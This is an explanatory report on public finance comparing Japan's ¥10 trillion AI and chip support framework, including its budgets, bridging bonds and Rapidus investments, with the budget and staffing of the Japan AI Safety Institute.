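# Japan's ¥10 trillion AI and semiconductor support framework compared with the resources of its AI Safety Institute

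## What are the chip and AI framework and the AI Safety Institute?

In November 2024 the Japanese government announced at least ¥10 trillion of public support for the semiconductor and artificial intelligence industries, to run until fiscal 2030. The plan's name is the AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework (the framework, for short). Nine months earlier the same government had founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small public body that studies how to test whether AI systems are safe. Their headline figures look like this:

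| | The framework | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Cabinet decision of 22 November 2024 | Founded on 14 February 2024 |
| Money | ¥10 trillion or more ($62 billion) | ¥380 million ($2.4 million) |
| Kind of figure | Planned minimum over seven years, to FY2030 | One appropriation, in the supplementary budget for FY2024 |
| People | None of its own: it is a funding plan | 31, some of whom also hold posts elsewhere |

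The figures for the framework come from *半導体政策の動向* (2025), an overview of chip policy by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The figures for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) come from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute.

The ¥10 trillion framework is roughly 26,000 times the AISI figure, but that ratio means little by itself because it compares a seven-year target that mixes subsidies, share purchases and loan guarantees with a single year's additional funding for an office. The smaller figure has also changed, since the FY2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion ($55 million) for AISI's expansion. Still, the government shares the worry behind the comparison. In METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a project plan for AISI, the ministry called the institute's staffing and budget weak and said that its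 safety and security functions were inadequate as a result.

Dollar amounts from here on use a rate of ¥160.9 to the dollar, rounded from the 17:00 quotation for 4 December 2026 in the Bank of Japan's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2026). Older articles give different dollar values for the same yen amounts. The Japan Times put ¥10 trillion at $65 billion when Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba unveiled the plan on 11 November 2024. The dollar value has fallen since then because the yen has weakened, not because the plan has shrunk.

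### Why Japan went back to subsidising chips

Japan's share of world semiconductor sales fell from half in 1988 to a tenth in 2019. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the country still had 84 chip plants, more than any other, but that they made too few high-end products and Japan imported 64% of its semiconductors. Then a global shortage threatened its car production. *Japan sees peril in U.S. chip hub to counter China* (2021), a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, was looking to expand abroad amid security concerns about China's territorial ambitions. At the time, TSMC was building a $12 billion plant in Arizona and only considering one in Japan.

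The framework enlarged a policy that was already three years old. METI published a new chip strategy in June 2021, and Yoshihide Suga's cabinet approved it the same month. Japan now ranked the chip industry with energy security and food supply, as Maurer (2021) observed in *Chip-Power gewinnt an strategischer Bedeutung*. Chandler and Barrett (2021), in *The decline of Japan’s once-formidable chip industry shows how quickly tech tides*, reported a call for at least ¥1 trillion that fiscal year (about $9 billion then, $6.2 billion now) and trillions more later. The next supplementary budget put ¥617 billion into plants for advanced chips, and by FY2024 four such budgets had brought the total to about ¥2.2 trillion, by METI's count.

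METI's goal is for companies that make chips in Japan to sell more than ¥15 trillion worth in 2030, up from ¥5 trillion in 2020. The ministry's slides show the world market growing from about ¥50 trillion to about ¥100 trillion over that decade. These figures imply that meeting the goal would raise Japan's share from about 10% to about 15%, still far below its share in 1988.

Chips are usually classed as "high-end" by their process node, a label in nanometres (billionths of a metre) for a generation of manufacturing technology. At smaller nodes, makers can fit more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area, and each calculation generally takes less energy. JASM, the TSMC-controlled company in Kumamoto, makes chips at the 22/28 and 12/16-nanometre nodes in its first plant. Rapidus, the state-backed company founded in 2022, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in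 Hokkaido. Older nodes still matter, especially for cars and industrial machines, and Japan has a tax credit for microcontrollers made at 28 nanometres and above.

The nanometre figure was once close to the size of a real part of the transistor, but it no longer measures anything specific. METI's *選定事業者の氏名又は名称及び実施計画の概要* (2025), the notice selecting Rapidus for support, therefore defines the eligible chip by the area of a six-transistor circuit rather than by the phrase "2 nanometres". The circuit must take up no more than 0.0187 square micrometres, the area of a square about 137 nanometres on a side. Its transistors must also be "gate-all-around", meaning that the electrode that switches the current surrounds the channel the current flows through.

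### Why Japan founded an AI Safety Institute

AISI grew out of international diplomacy over AI in 2023. Japan chaired the G7 that year, and at the Hiroshima summit in May the member states started the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation over common rules for advanced AI. By December it had produced a package that included guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November, and the British and American governments began creating institutes to work on testing AI models. In December, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert panel, that Japan would do the same. AISI opened on 14 February 2024.

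The Cabinet Office of Japan (2024) attributed AISI's creation to growing international interest in AI safety and the example of the United States and Britain. It described the institute's work in modest terms, saying AISI would examine methods for evaluating the safety of AI. METI's launch statement, reproduced in English in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), uses much the same wording. Later that year, the government's annual innovation strategy named AISI the central institution for AI safety in Japan, as the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) notes in its own presentation.

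AISI's role has since grown. By April 2026 the Cabinet Office of Japan was calling it a public third-party body that verifies the safety and reliability of AI from an expert and neutral position. Verifying models takes engineers, computing power and access to the models, while studying how to evaluate them takes a few specialists and a travel budget. The government set up AISI to study evaluation and then began to expect verification, which probably explains some of the mismatch between its tasks and its resources.

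### Who does what

METI runs chip policy. It drafts the strategy, approves companies' plans for subsidised plants and supervises the agency through which the state invests in Rapidus. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the ministries, leads on AI policy. The Ministry of Finance reviews each ministry's budget request, draws up the budget and issues the government's bonds, so both chip subsidies and AISI's grants need its approval.

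The agency, IPA, has a role in both the support framework and AISI. It began as a body for spreading the use of information technology, and its work now includes cybersecurity, data, digital skills and what it calls "strategic technology support". In June 2026 it changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency, and many documents still use the old name. IPA has housed AISI's secretariat since 2024. A year later the government changed the law so that IPA could also buy shares in chipmakers and guarantee their loans. DIGITIMES reported in February 2025 that the amendment was drafted with Rapidus specifically in mind.

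The state then bought shares in Rapidus through IPA, a public agency. It invested ¥100 billion in February 2026, which made it the largest shareholder, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). It added ¥150 billion in June, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus*. IPA therefore holds a Rapidus stake that cost ¥250 billion ($1.6 billion) and also employs or hosts the few dozen people who work on AI safety for the Japanese state.

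The money for these two tasks reaches IPA by separate routes, and AISI has no claim on the Rapidus funds. For the AISI project that METI described in January 2026, the Cabinet Office transfers funds to METI, which passes them to IPA as an operating grant (money that a ministry gives a public agency to run its work). IPA then commissions private companies for part of the work. For Rapidus, METI wrote in December 2025 that the government works out each investment or guarantee with private investors and banks, has an expert committee review it, and submits the necessary budget to the Diet, Japan's parliament, every year.

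AISI answers to other bodies besides IPA. METI and the Digital Agency, which runs the state's own digital services, jointly oversee its secretariat. A council of senior officials, led by the Cabinet Office, sits above the secretariat and settles government policy on AI safety. A steering committee of research institutes and less senior officials reviews AISI's projects. AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, chairs the committee and is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) counts 12 ministries and agencies in the arrangement, plus IPA and four research institutes.

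The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) describes itself as a "virtual organization" in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It complains that its members work under different rules for handling information and that the layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. It contrasts this with Britain, where one ministry contains both policy and technical staff. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft takes up a proposal from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party to make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of AISI's work, which would need a change in the law. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 had already placed a headquarters of all cabinet ministers at the top of AI policy.

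### How to read a Japanese budget figure

A Japanese fiscal year (FY) runs from April to March and is named after the year it starts in, so FY2026 began in April 2026. Ministries normally send their budget requests to the Ministry of Finance by the end of August. The cabinet adopts a draft of the initial budget in late December, and the Diet usually passes it before April. In most years the government also proposes a supplementary budget in the autumn or winter, often tied to an economic package.

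In early December 2026, every ministry's FY2027 figure is still a request, which is easy to mistake for an approved budget. In an example from outside chip policy, Japan Today's headline *Justice Ministry to double immigration-related budget for FY2027* sounds like a decision, but according to the article, the ministry "will seek" ¥80.7 billion, double the amount in the initial FY2026 budget.

Initial budgets leave out most of the early money for chips. Supplementary budgets provided all of the ¥2.2 trillion for advanced plants between FY2021 and FY2024, as well as AISI's ¥380 million and ¥8.8 billion. Supplementary money tends to arrive late in the fiscal year for which the Diet votes it. For example, METI's January 2026 plan for AISI draws on the FY2025 supplementary budget, but its schedule runs to March 2027, so most of the work falls in FY2026.

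Multi-year funds widen the gap further, because the Diet votes a lump sum into a fund that pays it out over several years as projects advance. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2024), a notice of further support for Rapidus, gives an example. The FY2023 supplementary budget put ¥677.3 billion into a fund for research on advanced communications and chips. In April 2024 METI drew on that sum to support Rapidus, setting a limit of ¥590 billion for FY2024, of which ¥536.5 billion was for making chips and ¥53.5 billion for packaging them.

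That ¥590 billion is the most Rapidus could receive for the year's work, and the state may end up paying less. It is also part of the ¥677.3 billion, so adding the two announcements together, one under FY2023 and the other under FY2024, counts it twice.

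## What does the ¥10 trillion cover, and how much has been committed?

The ¥10 trillion combines kinds of support that cost the state very different amounts. METI's summary of the 2025 bill that gave the plan a legal basis divides the total into about ¥6 trillion ($37 billion) of subsidies and commissioned research and at least ¥4 trillion ($25 billion) of financial support, meaning share purchases and loan guarantees. By April 2026 the government had budgeted about ¥3.3 trillion ($20 billion) for the framework, all but ¥250 billion of it for subsidies and research.

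A subsidy covers part of a company's costs, up to half for an advanced chip factory, while the state usually pays the full cost of research it commissions. Buying shares gives the state an asset that may gain or lose value, and a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails to repay. The ¥4 trillion could therefore produce anything from a profit to a heavy loss, and much depends on how Rapidus performs. IPA can buy Rapidus shares, guarantee its loans, and give it buildings and equipment as capital. It can also guarantee borrowing by computing-service companies that install powerful servers and cooling systems, so AI data centres can in principle draw on the ¥4 trillion.

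Ishiba gave few of these details on 11 November 2024. According to *Japan PM pledges fresh US$65bil aid for chips, AI*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, he ruled out deficit-financing bonds and his industry minister, Yoji Muto, ruled out tax rises. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, according to the same report, offers $39 billion in grants, $75 billion in loans and guarantees, and tax credits of up to 25%. At today's exchange rate, Japan's ¥6 trillion is almost as large as the American grants, but it also has to pay for AI.

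### What the targets rest on

Ishiba presented the public money as a way to attract more investment. The cabinet aimed to induce more than ¥50 trillion ($311 billion) of public and private investment over ten years, according to its decision of 22 November 2024, quoted in METI's slides. It also expected about ¥160 trillion ($994 billion) of economic effect from chip production and related activity. The reasoning is that companies hesitate to start long projects if government support could stop with the next budget, so a seven-year plan should make them readier to invest.

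The ¥50 trillion includes the government's own investment. If the whole ¥10 trillion falls within it, companies and their lenders would have to supply about ¥40 trillion. The actual split depends on how METI treats guarantees, because a guaranteed loan can be public support or private money depending on the count. The support runs to FY2030, while the investment target runs to about 2034. The cabinet referred only to "investment", but JIPDEC's *令和7年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2025) summarises a METI presentation that described the ¥50 trillion as capital investment, which would normally exclude much research.

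The cabinet set both targets without an accompanying calculation. Reaching ¥50 trillion would not prove that the policy worked, because the total would include plants that companies would have built without government support.

The ¥160 trillion "economic ripple effect" is not directly comparable with Japan's gross domestic product (GDP), which was about ¥669 trillion in 2025. In Japanese policy documents, the term usually means all the extra production that an activity sets off across industries. That total counts a silicon wafer once when its maker sells it and again in the price of the finished chip, whereas GDP counts only the value each company adds.

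METI commissioned the accounting firm EY to evaluate its chip subsidies, and EY used two standard methods. Input-output analysis traces an order through the supply chain, using a table of what each industry buys from the others, and generally assumes that suppliers can expand without pushing up prices. A general-equilibrium model lets prices and wages adjust, so a new chip plant can draw workers and materials away from other businesses. This makes it the better test of whether the country as a whole gains. EY finished its report in March 2025, four months after the cabinet announced the ¥160 trillion target, so it cannot have been the published basis for that target.

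The framework also serves METI's older goal of ¥15 trillion in chip sales in 2030, which looks less ambitious given newer figures. In March 2026, METI put sales of chips made in Japan at ¥7.4 trillion in 2020 and ¥9.4 trillion in 2024. The 2020 figure is well above METI's earlier starting point of ¥5 trillion, so the goal now means doubling sales instead of tripling them. METI also expects the world market to reach about ¥150 trillion in 2030, up from about ¥100 trillion in its earlier slides. Sales of ¥15 trillion would then give Japan about 10% of the market, roughly its 2019 share.

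METI credits its support for the growth in sales since 2021, but it expects the subsidised plants to have most of their effect from 2025 onwards. Plants that had barely started probably explain little of the rise up to 2024. The world market grew by 9.4% a year in dollars between 2020 and 2024, while Japanese sales grew by about 6% a year in yen. Japanese sales now have to grow by about 8% a year to reach ¥15 trillion.

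### Which earlier spending does not count

Muto said the framework was separate from the roughly ¥4 trillion that earlier supplementary budgets had set aside for chips, The Star reported. The two add up to about ¥14 trillion in chip and AI support from FY2021 to FY2030.

Of the ¥2.2 trillion for advanced chip plants, only the ¥471.4 billion in the FY2024 supplementary budget belongs to the ¥10 trillion framework. The other ¥1.7 trillion predates it. METI lists ¥617.0 billion for FY2021, ¥450.0 billion for FY2022 and ¥632.2 billion for FY2023. The rest of the older ¥4 trillion includes research money, such as the FY2023 fund from which METI supported Rapidus.

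Some summaries mix the framework's funding with earlier support. The OECD policy database's entry *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026) lists more than ¥920 billion for Rapidus among the framework's main benefits, although Bloomberg had counted ¥920 billion for the company in the earlier ¥4 trillion. The entry also lists the ¥471.4 billion for chip plants under FY2025, while METI lists it in the FY2024 supplementary budget.

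### What has the government budgeted so far?

METI's *AI・半導体産業基盤強化フレームにおける各予算事業について* (2026), dated 3 April 2026, lists the framework's budget items and is the best basis for a tally. The totals below are sums of those items.

| Budget | Status of the figure | Amount for the framework | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 supplementary | Budget | ¥1,463.0 billion | ¥991.6 billion for AI models and chip research; ¥471.4 billion for chip plants |
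| FY2025 initial | Budget | ¥332.8 billion | ¥161.7 billion for AI and chip research; ¥100.0 billion for shares in Rapidus |
| FY2025 supplementary | Budget | ¥252.5 billion | ¥153.7 billion for AI and chip research; ¥98.8 billion for shared chip facilities |
| FY2026 initial | Draft budget | ¥1,218.1 billion | ¥673.8 billion for AI and chip research; ¥387.3 billion for an AI model; ¥150.0 billion for shares in Rapidus |
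| **Total to April 2026** | | **¥3,266.4 billion** | |
| FY2027 | Request | No separate figure | Part of METI's total request of ¥7,726.8 billion |

The ¥3.27 trillion total is about a third of the promised minimum. Companies may have received much less so far, because most of the research and plant money goes into multi-year funds at NEDO, a public agency that finances industrial research.

The budgets contain about ¥3.0 trillion for subsidies and research, half of the planned ¥6 trillion. At the FY2026 rate, the government would spend the other half in about three years, before the framework ends. For financial support, the budgets contain only the ¥250 billion for Rapidus shares, about 6% of the planned ¥4 trillion. Guarantees could close much of that gap without appearing as spending, so the budgets alone don't show whether the government is on course for ¥10 trillion.

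Funding for AI and chips fell by 18% from FY2025 to FY2026, from ¥1,796 billion to ¥1,471 billion, if each initial budget is combined with the supplementary budget just before it. The OECD entry gives METI's FY2026 AI and chip budget as about ¥1.23 trillion, slightly more than the items in METI's list add up to, and describes it as nearly four times the roughly ¥330 billion of FY2025. That comparison uses only initial budgets and leaves out the supplementary budgets, which used to provide most of the money. The initial budget grew because the government moved chip support into it, which makes the support more predictable.

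Several of these amounts also appear in other official totals, so there is a risk of counting them twice:

- **AI spending.** The government's AI-related budget for FY2026 was ¥502.7 billion in draft, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), the briefing for a working group on AI and chips. The ¥387.3 billion AI model project makes up 77% of that sum and is also in the framework.
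- **Green-transition spending.** At least ¥417.5 billion of the framework's money up to the FY2025 supplementary budget comes from funds for Japan's shift away from fossil fuels. That includes ¥179.7 billion in the FY2025 initial budget, as METI notes in its request for the following year.
- **Rapidus shares.** The ¥250 billion in the budgets is the same money that IPA has since invested in the company.
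- **Sub-items.** METI lists research on energy-saving chips first as a total (¥9.8 billion in FY2025 and ¥6.0 billion in FY2026) and then again project by project.

### How much goes to chips, and how much to AI?

Most of the money cannot be assigned to either chips or AI, because 61% of the tally is for METI's largest research programme, which funds both. METI began the programme to develop technology for the networks that will follow 5G, and has since used it for advanced chips and AI models.

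| Purpose | Budgeted, FY2024 supplementary to FY2026 draft | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research on chips, AI models and computing, not split | ¥1,980.8 billion | 61% |
| Subsidies for chip plants | ¥471.4 billion | 14% |
| An AI model for robots and other machines | ¥387.3 billion | 12% |
| Shares in Rapidus | ¥250.0 billion | 8% |
| Other chip research and shared facilities | ¥175.9 billion | 5% |

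A further ¥1 billion pays for outside experts to examine support for next-generation chipmakers. At least 27% of the money is therefore for chips and at least 12% for AI models. The mixed programme probably leans towards chips, since it funds the development of next-generation manufacturing, which is what Rapidus does. The official documents don't give a more precise split. Even the Cabinet Office and METI's overview of AI spending lists the ¥153.7 billion from the FY2025 supplementary budget only as a total that includes an unspecified amount for AI work.

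The "shared facilities" let companies and universities design and make advanced chips with equipment they could not afford alone. Other research in that row covers less conventional designs, such as quantum computers, and low-power chips that process data inside devices such as cars and cameras instead of sending it to a data centre.

Computing capacity has no separate row because METI mostly funds it through other programmes. Since February 2024, METI's GENIAC scheme has subsidised the computing developers use to train generative AI models. It covers half the cost for large companies and two-thirds for small ones and start-ups, for six months at a time, with no upper limit. The mixed research programme, whose FY2025 purposes include computing resources, probably pays for at least some of this. The OECD entry also lists ¥72.5 billion in grants under the framework for AI supercomputers at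 five companies, including Sakura Internet and KDDI. METI's list of the framework's budget items does not include these grants, so they may come from earlier funding.

The clearest commitment to AI is the plan for a domestic foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to particular tasks. METI wants the model to handle images, sound, video and sensor readings as well as text, mainly so that it can control robots, factories and vehicles. On 30 June 2026 METI chose a group including SoftBank to receive as much as ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion), according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. The first payment, of about ¥390 billion, is due in FY2026 and corresponds to the ¥387.3 billion in the draft budget. The group could receive up to ¥610 billion more, depending on later budgets.

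The project's first goal is modest for that price. The developers are to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use, and only then add new kinds of data and stronger reasoning. The argument for funding it anyway is that a domestic developer could get data that is scarce on the web, such as recordings of factory work, because METI thinks manufacturers would be more willing to share it with one. If the full ¥1 trillion comes out of the framework, the project will take about a sixth of the ¥6 trillion for subsidies and research.

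The project also raised the government's total AI budget. In the summer of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office, ministries requested ¥188.9 billion for AI in FY2026, plus some items with no amount specified. That was slightly less than the ¥196.9 billion budgeted for FY2025. The draft FY2026 budget then came to ¥502.7 billion, but would have been about ¥115 billion without the new model.

### Has the 2026 Growth Strategy replaced the framework?

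Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, has kept the support for chips within a much larger plan. Japan's Growth Strategy of 21 July 2026 covers 17 fields, from AI and chips to shipbuilding and medicine, and projects more than ¥370 trillion ($2.3 trillion) of investment by FY2040. Like the framework's ¥50 trillion, this figure is an estimate of public and private investment combined, so it is not comparable with the ¥10 trillion of public support. The headline of The Business Times' *Japan’s PM Takaichi unveils 370 trillion yen long-term spending plan* (2026) makes it sound like a promise of government money.

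AI and chips account for ¥101.6 trillion of the strategy's ¥370 trillion, according to Yu (2026), in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*. That is twice the framework's investment target, but it is spread over a longer period, at nearly ¥7 trillion a year until FY2040 compared with ¥5 trillion a year under the framework. The figure may also have a broader scope, since the strategy's section on AI and chips includes robots and AI for particular industries. The strategy keeps the goal of ¥15 trillion in chip sales in 2030 and adds a goal of ¥40 trillion in 2040. It also states that support for research and production of advanced chips will continue.

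The larger change is in how ministries request money. The strategy creates a "strong and prosperous Japan" investment allocation within the budget for measures that should raise private investment and growth. Ministries can request what they think they need from it without the usual ceiling, and can list items without stating an amount. Their requests should normally follow multi-year plans, and the government is to cut programmes that attract little private investment. Li (2026), in *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*, described this as a relaxation of long-standing spending limits.

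For the framework, the government chose a special account, with funding secured for several years and bridging bonds to provide money early. It plans to use the same approach for the fields that matter most to economic security. In its November 2025 economic package, the cabinet cited the arrangements for AI and chips and for the green transition when it proposed new funding schemes for shipbuilding, quantum technology and critical minerals.

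The strategy doesn't mention the ¥10 trillion framework in its section on AI and chips or its chapter on funding. The government does not appear to have cancelled the framework, and the OECD still listed it as active at the end of July 2026, but in practice the new allocation seems to be absorbing it. METI planned to request ¥7,726.8 billion ($48 billion) for FY2027, including ¥4,525 billion from the new allocation for purposes that include AI and chips, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

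Jiji Press put the request at about two and a half times the previous level, but much of that rise again comes from moving money between budgets. Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets, so METI included costs that it would once have left for them. Zhitong Finance's *Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry applied for a record budget* (2026) gives a fairer baseline of ¥5.27 trillion, which combines the FY2026 initial budget with the supplementary budget before it. The request is a little under 50% higher than that.

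Neither report gives the share for AI and chips, and the ¥4,525 billion allocation also covers other industries. A year earlier, METI left the AI and chip amount blank in its FY2026 request, and the draft budget later included ¥1.2 trillion for them. The first firm figure for FY2027 should come with the cabinet's draft budget in late December 2026. If METI does not say how much of that figure counts towards the ¥10 trillion, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the government has kept its original promise.

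## How does the government raise the money?

The government currently borrows nearly all of the money. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* (2025) put the planned FY2026 budget for chips and AI at ¥1,239 billion ($7.7 billion), and about 95% of that comes from two kinds of bridging bonds. When the state issues these bonds, it names the future revenue that will repay them. Carbon charges will repay one kind, which Japan already used to fund its shift away from fossil fuels. The government created the other kind for the framework and will repay it with income from shares and other investments that the state already owns.

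The legal basis is two amendments that the cabinet sent to the Diet in February 2025 and the Diet passed that April. The first amends the 1970 law on promoting information processing, which also governs IPA. It lets the government issue the new bonds from FY2025 to FY2030 and lets IPA invest in a chipmaker. The second amends the law on special accounts to set up a separate account for the money.

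### Why the old method came under criticism

Until then, METI had raised chip money one supplementary budget at a time. The Ministry of Finance criticised this method in slides dated 1 November 2024 for its advisory council of business leaders and economists. It said the government had decided each year whether support was needed, and how much, without a medium-term strategy. Most of the money came from government bonds. METI paid it in lump sums into multi-year funds, where part of it lay idle while the state paid interest.

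In the handout *半導体基金に国費投入 7年間で 5.8兆円 さらに10兆円規模で支援？*, the Communist lawmaker Tatsumi (2025) used METI data to put the balance of the chip funds at ¥3.38 trillion ($21 billion) in FY2023. METI had already promised much of it to companies such as TSMC and Rapidus, so only part of it was uncommitted. Still, each percentage point of interest on such a balance costs the state about ¥34 billion a year.

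The Ministry of Finance proposed a different way to pay for plants, in which the Diet would authorise a multi-year commitment at the start and approve the money each year as it fell due. METI already sets a yearly ceiling on each plant's subsidy, so it knows roughly when it will need the money.

METI wanted to make the support predictable for companies and expected it to require large sums at once. The amendments make it only partly predictable. They permit borrowing until FY2030, but the Diet votes on the amount every year, and the provisions do not include the ¥10 trillion figure. A future Japanese government could therefore spend much less than that without changing the law. The American CHIPS Act, by contrast, specifies a total of $52.7 billion over five years, as the Ministry of Finance had pointed out to its advisers.

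### A chip account inside the energy budget

The new account is part of the energy special account, which also contains separate accounts for energy supply, electricity development and nuclear compensation. The legal basis for including chip and AI support is that better chips save power. Under the law, the government may issue the bonds for chip and AI measures that contribute to a stable and appropriate balance of energy supply and demand. The Ministry of Finance's slides illustrate the power savings with a simple rule that halving the length and width of a transistor's gate cuts its power use to a quarter, although modern chips no longer follow that rule closely.

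The arrangement is also practical for METI because the money for the green transition is already in the energy special account and can be moved to chips. Chips and AI take up nearly half of the ¥2,533.3 billion that Jiji Press reported for METI-related policies in that account for FY2026. They also receive more than METI's entire general-account budget, which the Ministry of Finance put at ¥869.4 billion.

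Money enters the chip and AI account from five main sources, and only one of them may repay its bonds:

| Source | What it may pay for | FY2025 initial budget | FY2026 draft budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and AI bonds | Support | None | ¥787.2 billion |
| Investment account of the fiscal loan programme | Support, and the bonds' repayment, interest and costs | ¥143.3 billion | Up to ¥57.8 billion, including any returned METI funds |
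| Energy supply account: green-transition money | Support | ¥179.7 billion | ¥387.3 billion |
| Energy supply account: oil and coal tax | Support | ¥9.8 billion | ¥6.7 billion |
| Unspent METI funds, returned through the general account | Support | None | Within the ¥57.8 billion above |
| **Total** | | **¥332.8 billion** | **¥1,239.0 billion** |

The FY2025 figures come from the Ministry of Finance's guide to special accounts, and the FY2026 energy transfers come from METI's summary of the draft budget. The ¥57.8 billion is the FY2026 total minus the bonds and the two energy transfers. The FY2026 total is about ¥21 billion larger than the sum of METI's project list, which leaves out interest and administration.

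The Japanese state uses its fiscal loan programme to lend to and invest in projects that serve public policy. The programme's investment account holds the state's shares in companies such as the telecoms group NTT and Japan Tobacco. It collects their dividends, along with payments from state-owned lenders such as the Japan Bank for International Cooperation. It normally reinvests this income in ventures that promise a return but are too risky for private investors alone.

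In FY2025 the investment account's ¥143.3 billion exactly covered ¥100 billion of new capital for IPA, ¥31.8 billion for shared chip facilities and ¥11.5 billion for research. The first ¥100 billion the state budgeted for Rapidus shares therefore came from its investment income, with no new borrowing.

The Ministry of Finance planned to sell none of these bonds under the initial FY2025 budget, added ¥25.6 billion with the supplementary budget in November 2025, and planned ¥787.2 billion ($4.9 billion) for FY2026. It kept the FY2026 figure when it revised its borrowing plan in June 2026. These are planned amounts, not confirmed sales. The law lets the ministry sell a fiscal year's bonds until the following 30 June, so it had until 30 June 2026 to sell the FY2025 bonds.

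The law allows the bond money to go to the chipmaker that METI selects, other advanced chip plants and their suppliers, chip research, powerful computers, basic AI software, and measures closely related to these. It does not list AI safety testing, so AISI would have to argue that its work is closely related to one of the listed uses.

### What happens to ¥100 billion

Suppose the government borrows ¥100 billion ($620 million) in FY2026 and spends it on shares in a chipmaker.

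1. The Ministry of Finance sells ¥100 billion of ten-year bonds. It normally sells these together with other government debt, so a buyer cannot tell which bonds pay for chips.
2. The proceeds enter the chip and AI account. METI passes them to IPA as capital, and IPA buys the shares.
3. The investment account covers the interest. At 2.345%, the ten-year yield on 31 March 2026 in the Ministry of Finance's *債務管理リポート 2026* (2026), that comes to about ¥2.3 billion a year.
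4. The bonds mature in FY2036. The investment account supplies, say, ¥40 billion, and the ministry sells ¥60 billion of refinancing bonds to cover the rest. The original investors get their full ¥100 billion back.
5. In FY2046 the investment account supplies another ¥40 billion, and the ministry refinances the last ¥20 billion for four years.
6. In FY2050, the legal deadline, the investment account repays the last ¥20 billion.

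If interest rates stayed the same, the state would pay about ¥39 billion in interest, for a total of ¥139 billion. The ¥40 billion instalments are an assumption. The Ministry of Finance's *債務管理リポート 2025* (2025) explains that the amount the ministry refinances depends on how much the investment account transfers. The ministry does not need the Diet to approve a limit on refinancing bonds, because they replace old debt instead of adding to it.

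The FY2050 deadline is stricter than Japan's usual practice. The government repays most of its bonds over 60 years, a sixth every decade if it uses ten-year bonds. At the same interest rate, borrowing ¥100 billion on that schedule would cost about ¥82 billion in interest.

The state's return depends on how the chipmaker performs. If the company prospers, IPA can earn dividends or sell its shares and pay some of the proceeds into the chip and AI account. That account can then return money to the investment account, up to the amount it received. If the company fails, the shares lose their value, but the investment account still has to repay the bonds. If METI had spent the ¥100 billion on subsidies instead, the state would usually get nothing back directly and would have to rely on extra tax revenue and other economic benefits.

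### What IPA can do with the money

IPA's strongest new powers apply only to a company that METI has selected. METI first designates a type of chip that can process extremely large amounts of data at very high speed and that Japan does not reliably produce. It then invites companies to submit plans, checks that each has the necessary technical basis, and picks the one it considers most suitable. Besides buying that company's shares and guaranteeing its debts, IPA can then help it in three other ways, according to METI's outline of the law:

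- **Contributions in kind.** IPA can ask a national research agency to hand over buildings or equipment free of charge, and then pass them to the company in exchange for shares. The state pays the full cost of Rapidus's research, so a public agency may own the equipment that the company needs for production.
- **Subordinated loans and bonds.** IPA can lend on terms that put it behind other creditors if the company fails. This makes it safer for banks to lend.
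- **Interest subsidies.** IPA can pay lenders part of the interest, which makes the company's loans cheaper.

Companies that provide computing services do not have to win a contest to get support from IPA, but IPA can only guarantee their debts. The debts must be for installing large AI servers or other equipment that METI specifies. The chip and AI account can also give IPA capital for these guarantees.

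IPA must follow written standards when it invests, lends or gives guarantees. The industry minister approves these standards after consulting the finance minister, so the Ministry of Finance has some influence over the risks IPA takes. But METI designates the chip, selects the company and approves the standards, and is also responsible for the industry's success. It may therefore find it hard to stop supporting a company it chose.

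### Does this avoid deficit bonds and tax rises?

When Ishiba announced the framework, he ruled out deficit-financing bonds, and his industry minister ruled out tax rises. Ten days earlier, the Nikkei newspaper had reported a plan for bonds "backed by" state assets such as NTT shares, according to The Star. In the final design, however, bondholders rely on the government's general ability to pay, as they do with its other debt, and the government does not pledge the shares as security.

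Ishiba's promise holds in the legal sense. Japan's Public Finance Act requires the state to cover its spending without borrowing, except for public works, share purchases and loans. Bonds for those purposes are called "construction bonds". To borrow for anything else, the government needs a special law, and it usually issues what the Ministry of Finance calls "special bonds", commonly known as deficit bonds. The chip and AI bonds also needed a special law to set aside the same rule, but they differ from deficit bonds in having a named source of repayment and an earlier deadline.

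The exemption matters most for subsidies and research. The government could have bought Rapidus shares with construction bonds, since share purchases already fall within the exceptions. But a research grant leaves the state with no asset to sell, and borrowing to fund one has much the same effect on public debt whatever the bond is called. The Ministry of Finance counts the chip and AI bonds as ordinary government debt, though its ¥29.6 trillion figure for new construction and deficit bonds in the initial FY2026 budget excludes about ¥2.3 trillion of bridging bonds of all kinds.

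The government financed METI's old chip funds largely with bonds, so when it moves unspent money returned from them into the new account, it is partly reusing earlier borrowing. It could have used that money to borrow less instead.

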